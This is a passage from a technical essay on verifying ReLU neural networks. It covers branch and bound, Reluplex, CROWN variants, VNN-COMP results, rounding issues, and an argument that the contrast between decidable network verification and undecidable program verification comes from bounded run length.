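Now y can reach 1.2 only if x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.8, which puts s between −0.2 and 0.2 and lowers the upper bound on y to 1.1. This rules out 1.2 without splitting into cases. The same step does not help prove y ≤ 1, because x₁ + x₂ > 1 still lets s come arbitrarily close to −1 and 1.

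*Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023) notes that both network verification and program verification use polyhedra, which are sets described by linear inequalities.

### Splitting into cases

To prove y ≤ 1, the verifier splits the one unstable ReLU into its two cases. As in the earlier proof of this property, y is x₁ if s ≥ 0 and x₂ if s ≤ 0, and neither exceeds 1. The linear expressions matter here too, because for s ≥ 0, y is (x₁ − x₂) + x₂, and interval arithmetic can't cancel x₂, so it would still give a bound of 2.

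This method is called branch and bound. The verifier calculates a bound and, if the bound is inconclusive, splits one unstable ReLU and calculates a bound for each half. It continues until it has a proof for every part or finds a counterexample. Symbolic execution also splits cases, but it takes the branches in the order the program reaches them. A network verifier can start with whichever ReLU seems most likely to improve the bound and leave the others relaxed.

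With n unstable ReLUs, the verifier may still create 2ⁿ parts, so the method helps only when most parts need few splits.

### Reluplex

A standard SMT solver tries the two cases of each ReLU in turn. Katz and colleagues, who came to the problem from SMT solving, designed their 2017 algorithm, Reluplex, to delay this for as long as possible. It extends the simplex method, which searches for a solution to linear constraints by changing one variable at a time until all are within their limits. Reluplex treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables and temporarily allows their values to violate the ReLU function.

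On the max network, a search for an input with y ≥ 0.95 could go as follows:

1. All variables start at 0. Since y is too small, the algorithm raises it to 0.95.
2. The equation y = s′ + t′ − u′ no longer holds, so s′ also becomes 0.95.
3. Now s′ is 0.95 but s is 0, which breaks the ReLU. The algorithm sets s to 0.95.
4. The equation s = x₁ − x₂ then requires x₁ = 0.95.

Every constraint now holds, so x₁ = 0.95, x₂ = 0 is a counterexample to y ≤ 0.9. The algorithm found it without having to decide whether any ReLU was active. It splits a ReLU only after repairing it five times. It also keeps tightening the bounds on all variables, and Katz and colleagues often found that once about 10% of the ReLUs had been split, the bounds determined whether each of the others was active.

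"Reluplex: An Efficient SMT Solver for Verifying Deep Neural Networks" compares Reluplex with general solvers on eight simple queries about two aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with 300 ReLUs. All eight queries had solutions, and the time limit was four hours. Z3 and CVC4 solved none, Yices and MathSAT solved two each, and Gurobi, a solver for linear and integer programs, solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on any of them. Gurobi was fast when it did not have to split the problem into cases and otherwise ran out of time.

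Proofs took much longer. Reluplex needed about four and a half days in total to prove one property for 41 of the 45 networks, and it ran out of time on the other four. It made about 37,000 splits per proof, far fewer than the 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) conceivable patterns.

Ehlers's Planet stays closer to ordinary SAT solving. A SAT solver picks the state of one ReLU after another, and a linear program checks whether the choices so far are compatible with the triangles of the remaining ReLUs. If they aren't, Planet looks for a small group of choices that already conflict and adds a clause forbidding that combination for the rest of the search.

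### Bounds that a graphics processor can calculate

Branch and bound may need thousands of bounds, and solving a linear program for each one takes a long time. CROWN instead keeps just one upper and one lower line for each unstable ReLU. It starts from the output and substitutes these lines backwards, layer by layer, which leaves a linear bound in the inputs, such as (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2. This expression is largest when every input with a positive coefficient takes its highest value and every other input takes its lowest. The calculation is mostly matrix multiplication, which graphics processors do quickly and for many cases at once.

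For the lower line, any slope α between 0 and 1 is valid, since s′ ≥ αs. The best choice depends on the property. To prove y ≥ x₁ in the max network, one can use

y − x₁ ≥ α(x₁ − x₂) + x₂ − x₁ = (1 − α)(x₂ − x₁).

The lowest value of the right-hand side is α − 1, so α = 1 proves the property, while α = 0 gives a bound of only −1. The better choice for y ≥ x₂ is α = 0. A refinement called α-CROWN adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent, much as training adjusts a network's weights.

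CROWN on its own can't make full use of the condition that defines a case. Suppose the verifier is in the case s ≤ 0 and again wants to prove y ≥ x₁. Here y = x₂, and over the whole input square x₂ − x₁ can be as low as −1, although the case only includes inputs with x₁ ≤ x₂. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, solve this by adding the condition to the bound with a weight β ≥ 0. Since x₁ − x₂ is never positive in this case,

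y − x₁ ≥ x₂ − x₁ + β(x₁ − x₂) = (1 − β)(x₂ − x₁),

and β = 1 gives the required bound of 0.

The weights can also show that a case is impossible. If one split requires x ≥ 0.6 and another requires x ≤ 0.4, the two added terms are β(0.6 − x) and β(x − 0.4), which sum to 0.2β. The lower bound then rises without limit as β grows, and the verifier can drop the case. This again prunes an infeasible path, but without calling a solver. On a standard set of image queries, Wang and colleagues report speeds up to a thousand times those of branch and bound with linear programs.

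### Results of the network verification competition

These methods are the core of α,β-CROWN, which won VNN-COMP, the annual competition for network verifiers, every year from 2021 to 2025, according to *Clip-and-Verify* by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues. The paper adds a step that discards parts of the input region that can't contain a violation, much like the narrowing in the 1.2 example. The tool's developers say this can cut running time by more than half on queries about controller stability.

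*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that NeuralSAT came second and PyRAT third. Both adapt methods from program verification. NeuralSAT has the structure of an SMT solver and learns clauses from conflicts, while PyRAT is an abstract interpreter.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, whose main track had 3,373 queries. α,β-CROWN won again, solving 3,164 of them (94%). Vibecheck, a new tool that its developers wrote in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, solved 3,108 (92%). PyRAT solved 2,679 and NeuralSAT 2,637. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches for counterexamples and calculates CROWN bounds but never splits a ReLU, solved 1,551.

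| Queries about | Parameters per network | Solved by α,β-CROWN | Solved by SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|
| sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 | 823 |
| aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 of 186 | 92 |
| networks built from SAT formulas | 100 to 35,000 | 100 of 100 | 65 |
| small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 | 0 |
| fully connected image classifiers (CORA) | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 152 of 180 | 147 |
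| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 | 33 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 | 35 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 | 0 |

Progress since 2017 is clearest on the collision-avoidance networks. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each solved all 186 queries with a limit of 116 seconds per query. These include the five on which Reluplex timed out, though today's tools also run on much faster hardware.

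We can infer little about any particular network from the total of 94%. Almost a third of the queries concern the tiny sentence classifiers. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet queries were filtered to remove those that plain CROWN could prove, so all of SuperSimple's successes there are counterexamples. A less selective test used six image classifiers trained to be easy to verify, with 10,000 robustness queries for each. With 1,000 seconds per query, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 5% of the queries.

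The number of parameters is also a poor guide to difficulty. The VGG-16 queries perturb anywhere from one pixel to all 150,528 input values. When only a few pixels can change, and only slightly, most ReLUs probably stay stable. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, but they also multiply variables and use exponentials, which linear bounds enclose less tightly.

One group of queries directly tests how much stable ReLUs matter. A tool called ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function with fewer stable ReLUs. For an x between 0 and 1, for example, one could replace ReLU(x), which is stable, with

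ReLU(x − 0.5) − ReLU(0.5 − x) + 0.5,

which also equals x but contains two unstable ReLUs. The developers of ReluSplitter report that such changes make properties harder to verify. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck still solved all 120 queries in this group, while SuperSimple solved 52.

The networks built from SAT formulas allow the closest comparison with software verifiers, because they use the same construction as the C programs of Manino and colleagues. The networks have at most 100 variables and the C programs at most 144. Four network verifiers solved all 100 queries, with an average time limit of about 100 seconds per query. The best software verifier solved 41 of 96, with up to 15 minutes for each.

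These scores depend partly on trust, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer and accept a claimed proof unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. For the vision transformers, a tool called ACT claimed proofs for all 200 queries, far more than any other tool. Ladner and colleagues point out that this set contains hardly any queries with counterexamples, so it may not reveal wrong proofs.

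### Why bits make dense layers hard

In linear arithmetic, multiplying a variable by a weight adds one coefficient to an equation. CBMC and similar tools instead turn every number into bits and every operation into a logic circuit. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant bits, and in a typical weight about half of them are 1. The circuit for one product therefore has to add about twelve shifted copies of the other number, which takes more than 250 one-bit adders, or over a thousand logic gates. DeepCheck's small digit classifier has 8,140 multiplications, so it would need around ten million gates for the products, plus further circuits to line them up, add them and round the results.

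A SAT solver draws conclusions by fixing individual bits, but knowing a number's range often doesn't determine any of its bits. In binary, 0.4 begins 0.0110 and 0.6 begins 0.1001, so knowing that a pixel lies between 0.4 and 0.6 determines no digit after the point. A network verifier can add up the ranges of 784 such pixels, each multiplied by its weight, and may find immediately that the sum is always positive. A SAT solver can reach the same conclusion but may have to work through a huge number of bit combinations first.

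Dense layers make this worse because every neuron takes every output of the previous layer as input. A software verifier can delete variables that have no effect on a given assertion, and ordinary code has many of these, but a dense network usually has none. Fixing one neuron also constrains the next layer very little, because it is only one of hundreds of terms there.

Bit-level encoding explains only part of the difference. In the comparison by Katz and colleagues, the SMT solvers worked with exact real numbers, yet none solved more than two of the eight queries. They attribute this to the solvers' lack of direct support for ReLUs and to the slowness of exact arithmetic. Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic.

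### Exact numbers and rounded numbers

Most network verifiers also solve an easier problem, because they ignore rounding in the network. Many also round in their own calculations. Katz and colleagues measured the accumulated error in Reluplex at regular intervals and corrected it when it exceeded one millionth, but they say this doesn't guarantee correct answers. PyRAT is an exception, since its developers say its results account for floating-point rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

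The competition has faced the same problem. Earlier rounds accepted counterexamples that broke the constraints by a small margin, so one tool could prove a property and another refute it, with both counted as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must satisfy its constraints exactly, and the organisers run the network on that input with one fixed version of a standard program. If the output misses the forbidden set by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result doesn't count against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise because the fixed program's output is itself rounded.

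Even the proof for the max network depends on exact arithmetic. In the case s ≥ 0, it uses the fact that (x₁ − x₂) + x₂ equals x₁, which isn't always true after rounding. The property y ≤ 1 still holds in 32-bit arithmetic because rounding the subtraction introduces an error of at most 2⁻²⁵. The next representable number above 1 is 2⁻²³ away, so the final addition rounds any excess back down to 1. A software verifier has to establish facts like this for every operation in the network.

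## Is the contrast with undecidable program verification misleading?

An algorithm can decide every verification query about feedforward ReLU networks, and no algorithm can do the same for all programs. Both statements are true. They mislead only if someone concludes that networks are easier to verify because they are networks. The argument against that conclusion has three premises:

1. Every feedforward ReLU network translates into a loop-free program in linear arithmetic that computes the same function and is about as long.
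2. Deciding whether a loop-free program in linear arithmetic can violate an assertion is NP-complete, whether or not the program came from a network.
3. As long as the arithmetic is linear, program verification is undecidable only if loops or recursion allow runs of any length.

It follows that the difference in decidability comes from the length of the runs. The table shows this for networks and programs separately:

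| | The code fixes the length of a run | Runs can have any length |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | feedforward ReLU network: NP-complete | ReLU network inside a loop: undecidable |
| Programs | loop-free program in linear arithmetic: NP-complete | program with loops and unbounded integers: undecidable |

Networks and programs have the same complexity within each column. The usual contrast compares the top left entry with the bottom right one, which differ in both row and column.

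The third premise is limited to linear arithmetic because verifying loop-free programs that multiply unbounded integers is undecidable. But verifying feedforward networks with squaring activations and integer inputs is also undecidable, so this exception doesn't distinguish networks from programs either.

The second premise rests on a theorem about linear arithmetic rather than a discovery about networks. In 1985 Eduardo Sontag classified statements about real numbers that use only linear arithmetic. He showed that deciding such a statement is in NP if it claims only that numbers with certain properties exist. Wurm points out that the usual proof of NP membership for ReLU networks is the simplest case of this theorem. A loop-free program in linear arithmetic also translates into such a statement, so the theorem covers it.

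Sontag's theorem also covers harder questions. Suppose an attacker has planted a backdoor in an image classifier, and we want to know whether some small pattern makes the network mislabel every image in a set. This question combines "there exists" with "for every". Wurm proves that if the pattern's values come from a finite list, the question is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class that contains NP and is probably larger. One could also ask whether some configuration setting makes a loop-free program fail on every input, and Sontag's theorem puts that question in the same class.

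The parallel between networks and programs also holds for nonlinear arithmetic. If memory faults can shift the weights, the verifier must treat the weights as unknowns, and even a network without activation functions computes products such as w₂ · w₁ · x. Wurm shows that verification is then as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. A program that multiplies two of its inputs also requires nonlinear arithmetic.

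### What authors say about the contrast

Surveys tend to present the two halves of the contrast separately. Urban and Miné use Rice's theorem to explain why program verifiers have to compromise, and much later remark that ReLU constraints make a query NP-complete, but they don't compare the two results. In their view, the main differences between machine-learned and traditional software come from the development process, since training is highly non-deterministic and safety standards require predictability. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) has a section on the complexity of verification, but it covers only how to measure a network's size, either by its hidden neurons or by its inputs.

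Outside their footnote on undecidability, Manino and colleagues name two crucial differences between software and network verification, and neither involves loops. Software verifiers have to follow the rules of finite number types and make assumptions about memory and external libraries.

Sälzer and Lange come closer to a contrast in principle. They write that reachability in programs with discrete states depends on the length of a connection. In a network, the number of layers fixes the length, but the width of the continuous state space may make an output unreachable. The examples used so far fit this description. To find the bug in the counter program, a checker had to follow the loop for eleven passes. Every run of the max network takes the same few steps, and checking it is difficult because there are infinitely many inputs. But a loop-free program with real inputs also has a fixed length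 and a continuous state space, so in these terms it belongs with the networks.

Authors disagree about whether a network is a program. Albarghouthi says it is, and jokes that networks are ugly programs, while Bollig doesn't count them as programs in the usual sense because of their origin. Cordeiro and colleagues describe the common view that networks are programs that emerge from data, and call the resulting division between the two research fields unfortunate. This disagreement is about where the code comes from, but the first premise requires only that the network and the code compute the same function. People also call compiled machine code a program, even though no person wrote it.

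### Software with built-in limits

One could object that a network's architecture fixes the length of its computation, whereas a bounded model checker imposes a limit on the program from outside and ignores longer runs. It therefore seems misleading to call both "bounded".

This is a good reason not to equate a feedforward network with the first k passes of an endless loop. But the argument only needs programs with a built-in bound on how long they run, and some programmers write such programs deliberately. *The Power of 10*, by Holzmann at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, sets out ten rules for safety-critical code. The first bans direct and indirect recursion. The second requires every loop to have a fixed upper bound that a checking tool can easily prove without running the program.

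A search through a linked list shows what the second rule does. Each item points to the next, and the search normally stops at the last one. If a fault makes the last item point back to the first, the search never ends. A programmer who follows the rule would write something like

```
for (i = 0; i < 1000 && p != NULL; i++)
    p = p->next;
```

This loop visits at most 1,000 items, whatever state the list is in, so 1,000 copies of its body cover every run. Holzmann makes an exception for loops meant to run forever, such as the one in a scheduler. A program that follows the rules can therefore have the same structure as a neural network controller, with a bounded computation inside an endless loop.

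Linux once had an even stricter rule for eBPF programs, which are small programs that users can run inside the kernel (the core of the operating system), for instance to filter network traffic. An endless loop there could freeze the machine, so a verifier inspects each program before the kernel loads it. Corbet (2018), in *Bounded loops in BPF programs*, reports that this verifier rejected every program that contained a loop, including many useful ones. Programmers who needed a loop had the compiler unroll it. Apart from its calls to kernel functions, the result was a loop-free program on fixed-width integers, for which checking an assertion is in NP.

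The patch *bpf: introduce bounded loops* (Starovoitov, 2019) relaxed the rule by making the verifier simulate every pass of a loop. The verifier still always halts because, according to a reader's comment in LWN's *Comments on "Bounded loops in BPF for the 5.3 kernel"*, it rejects the program after processing a million instructions. Later versions of Linux added a function that runs a loop up to about eight million times. ebpfchirp's *Loops and Iterators in eBPF* explains that the verifier checks the body of such a loop only once, because the function guarantees that the loop ends. The number of passes still has a fixed bound, but unrolling the loop could take about eight million copies of its body.

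These examples show that a program can have a built-in limit, as a network does, but they are exceptions. Most software has loops without an obvious bound, whereas every feedforward network has a limit by construction. The objection is therefore right about typical code. A randomly chosen network is much more likely than a randomly chosen program to belong to a decidable class.

Complete network verifiers avoid Rice's theorem by handling only a subset of programs. Their users may not notice this restriction, because the subset includes all the networks they want to check.

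### Undecidability of a single program

No single program is undecidable to verify. Suppose n can be any integer, however large, in the program

```
n = 4;
while (1) {
    assert(is_sum_of_two_primes(n));
    n = n + 2;
}
```

The assertion fails if some even number greater than 2 is not the sum of two primes. In 1742 Goldbach conjectured, in effect, that there is no such number, and mathematicians spent centuries trying to prove it. The verification problem for this one program is still trivially decidable, because either an algorithm that always prints "holds" or one that always prints "fails" is correct, even if nobody can tell which.

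Decidability, like NP-completeness, describes a family of questions, so comparing classes tells us nothing about any particular network or program. But if the code is known to belong to a decidable class, a known algorithm will settle the question, given enough time.

But every program belongs to many classes, and a class is only useful here if its members are easy to recognise. Verification is decidable for the class of all correct programs, since a tool can always answer "holds", but finding out whether a program belongs to that class is the original problem. Loop-free code is easy to recognise, because a tool only has to look for backward jumps and for functions that call themselves, directly or through others. A translated network passes this test, and the fact that it also belongs to the class of all programs doesn't make it harder to verify.

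### Finite computers and the cost of checking

Real computers have finite memory, so verification is decidable for every program that runs on them. One could conclude that decidability is irrelevant and that only the amount of computation required matters.

In theory, a smaller difference remains, because checking finite-memory programs is PSPACE-complete with loops and NP-complete without them. The difference comes from the loops, so it also applies to a network run inside a loop on the same computer.

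Decidability is a poor guide to how much computation a problem takes in practice. Urban and Miné note in their 2021 survey that computing the exact set of values a program's variables can reach is undecidable if the variables are unbounded, and at best takes an enormous amount of computation if they are ordinary 32-bit integers. Program analysers avoid this by approximating. One of them, Astrée, checks C programs of up to a few million lines, including their loops, for errors such as overflows and invalid memory accesses, and raises very few false alarms on the aircraft software it was designed for. By contrast, according to the survey, complete verifiers generally needed several hours for neural networks with hundreds or thousands of neurons.

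The two tasks aren't equivalent, because Astrée looks for particular kinds of error and may raise false alarms, whereas a complete network verifier has to answer every query correctly. Network verifiers have also become much faster since 2021. Even so, anyone who used decidability to predict which kind of code was easier to check in 2021 would have been wrong.

Researchers who wanted to check larger networks made the same compromise as the developers of Astrée. Urban and Miné describe incomplete verifiers that took at most a few minutes on networks with thousands of neurons, but could fail to prove a property that holds. Rice's theorem makes some compromise unavoidable for programs in general, whereas researchers compromise on networks to save time, since an algorithm can always find the exact answer.

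### The advantage of having no loops

Even if the argument is right, the absence of loops makes networks easier to verify, because nobody has to find a loop invariant. This is probably the most useful point in the contrast.

Some networks lack this advantage. An equilibrium network applies the same layer again and again until the values settle. Take a single neuron that starts at z = 0 and repeatedly computes

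z = ReLU(z/2 + x),

where x is between 0 and 1. For x = 1, z takes the values 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, and approaches 2. An analyser that tracks the range of z for all inputs gets 0 to 1, then 0 to 1.5, then 0 to 1.75, and never finishes.

*Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* (2021) discusses this problem for a type of equilibrium network called a monDEQ. According to the paper, analysers can handle bounded loops directly, but unbounded ones usually need widening, which replaces a growing bound with a much larger one, such as infinity. The final range can then be far too wide unless the analyser uses the loop's exit condition precisely. In the example, the range from 0 to 2 would be a good invariant, because z/2 + x is at most 2 whenever z is at most 2 and x is at most 1, but the analyser still has to find the upper bound of 2.

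We can also avoid the loop for this neuron by defining its output as the exact limit and solving the equation z = ReLU(z/2 + x). The equation has exactly one solution for each allowed x, z = 2x, and fits into linear arithmetic like any other ReLU, so the query is in NP again. However, this result applies to the exact limit, and a computer stops slightly before reaching it.

Other loop-free programs share the advantage. A decision tree, for example, classifies an input with a series of yes-or-no tests, which amount to nested `if` statements. Urban and Miné describe a method by Calzavara, Ferrara and Lucchese that turns a decision tree, together with the changes an attacker can make to its input, into a loop-free program. A standard program analyser can then check that program without searching for an invariant.

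### Properties that nobody can write down

A decidable query is useful only if it expresses something people want to know. We can specify a sorting program in one sentence by requiring that its output contain the same items as the input, in ascending order. Bollig gives termination as another natural requirement for programs. Nobody can write a comparable formula for "this image contains a pedestrian". Albarghouthi and others in the field argue that specification is harder than verification.

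Robustness avoids the problem by referring to examples. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that a specification should cover the inputs a network will actually meet, but these usually have no precise definition. The most common substitute is a small region around each training example. For handwritten digits with 784 pixels, a region that lets every pixel change by 0.1 contains at most 0.2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁻⁵⁴⁸, of all possible images. The regions around all 60,000 training images in MNIST, the standard digit collection, together contain at most about 10⁻⁵⁴³. These fractions make the coverage look worse than it is, since almost all possible images are meaningless noise. Still, a new handwritten 7 can easily lie outside every region. Robustness also doesn't show that the label is right, because a network can classify a 7 and every nearby image as a 1.

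This objection doesn't affect the complexity results, and the difficulty comes more from the task than from the network. A hand-programmed pedestrian detector would be just as hard to specify. Some networks do have a complete reference. The collision-avoidance networks replace a very large table of rules, as Albarghouthi explains, and Urban and Miné suggest measuring how far such a network can deviate from the original. One can write a finite table as a series of `if` statements, so if its entries are constants, this comparison is also a question about loop-free code in linear arithmetic.

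The objection weakens the idea that decidability makes networks easier to verify in practice. Many valuable checks on programs need no description of the task, such as whether a program always terminates, divides by zero or reads memory that doesn't belong to it. These checks are trivial for a feedforward ReLU network in exact arithmetic, because it always terminates and contains no divisions or memory accesses. The properties left to verify are mostly about how the outputs should depend on the inputs, which people find hardest to specify.
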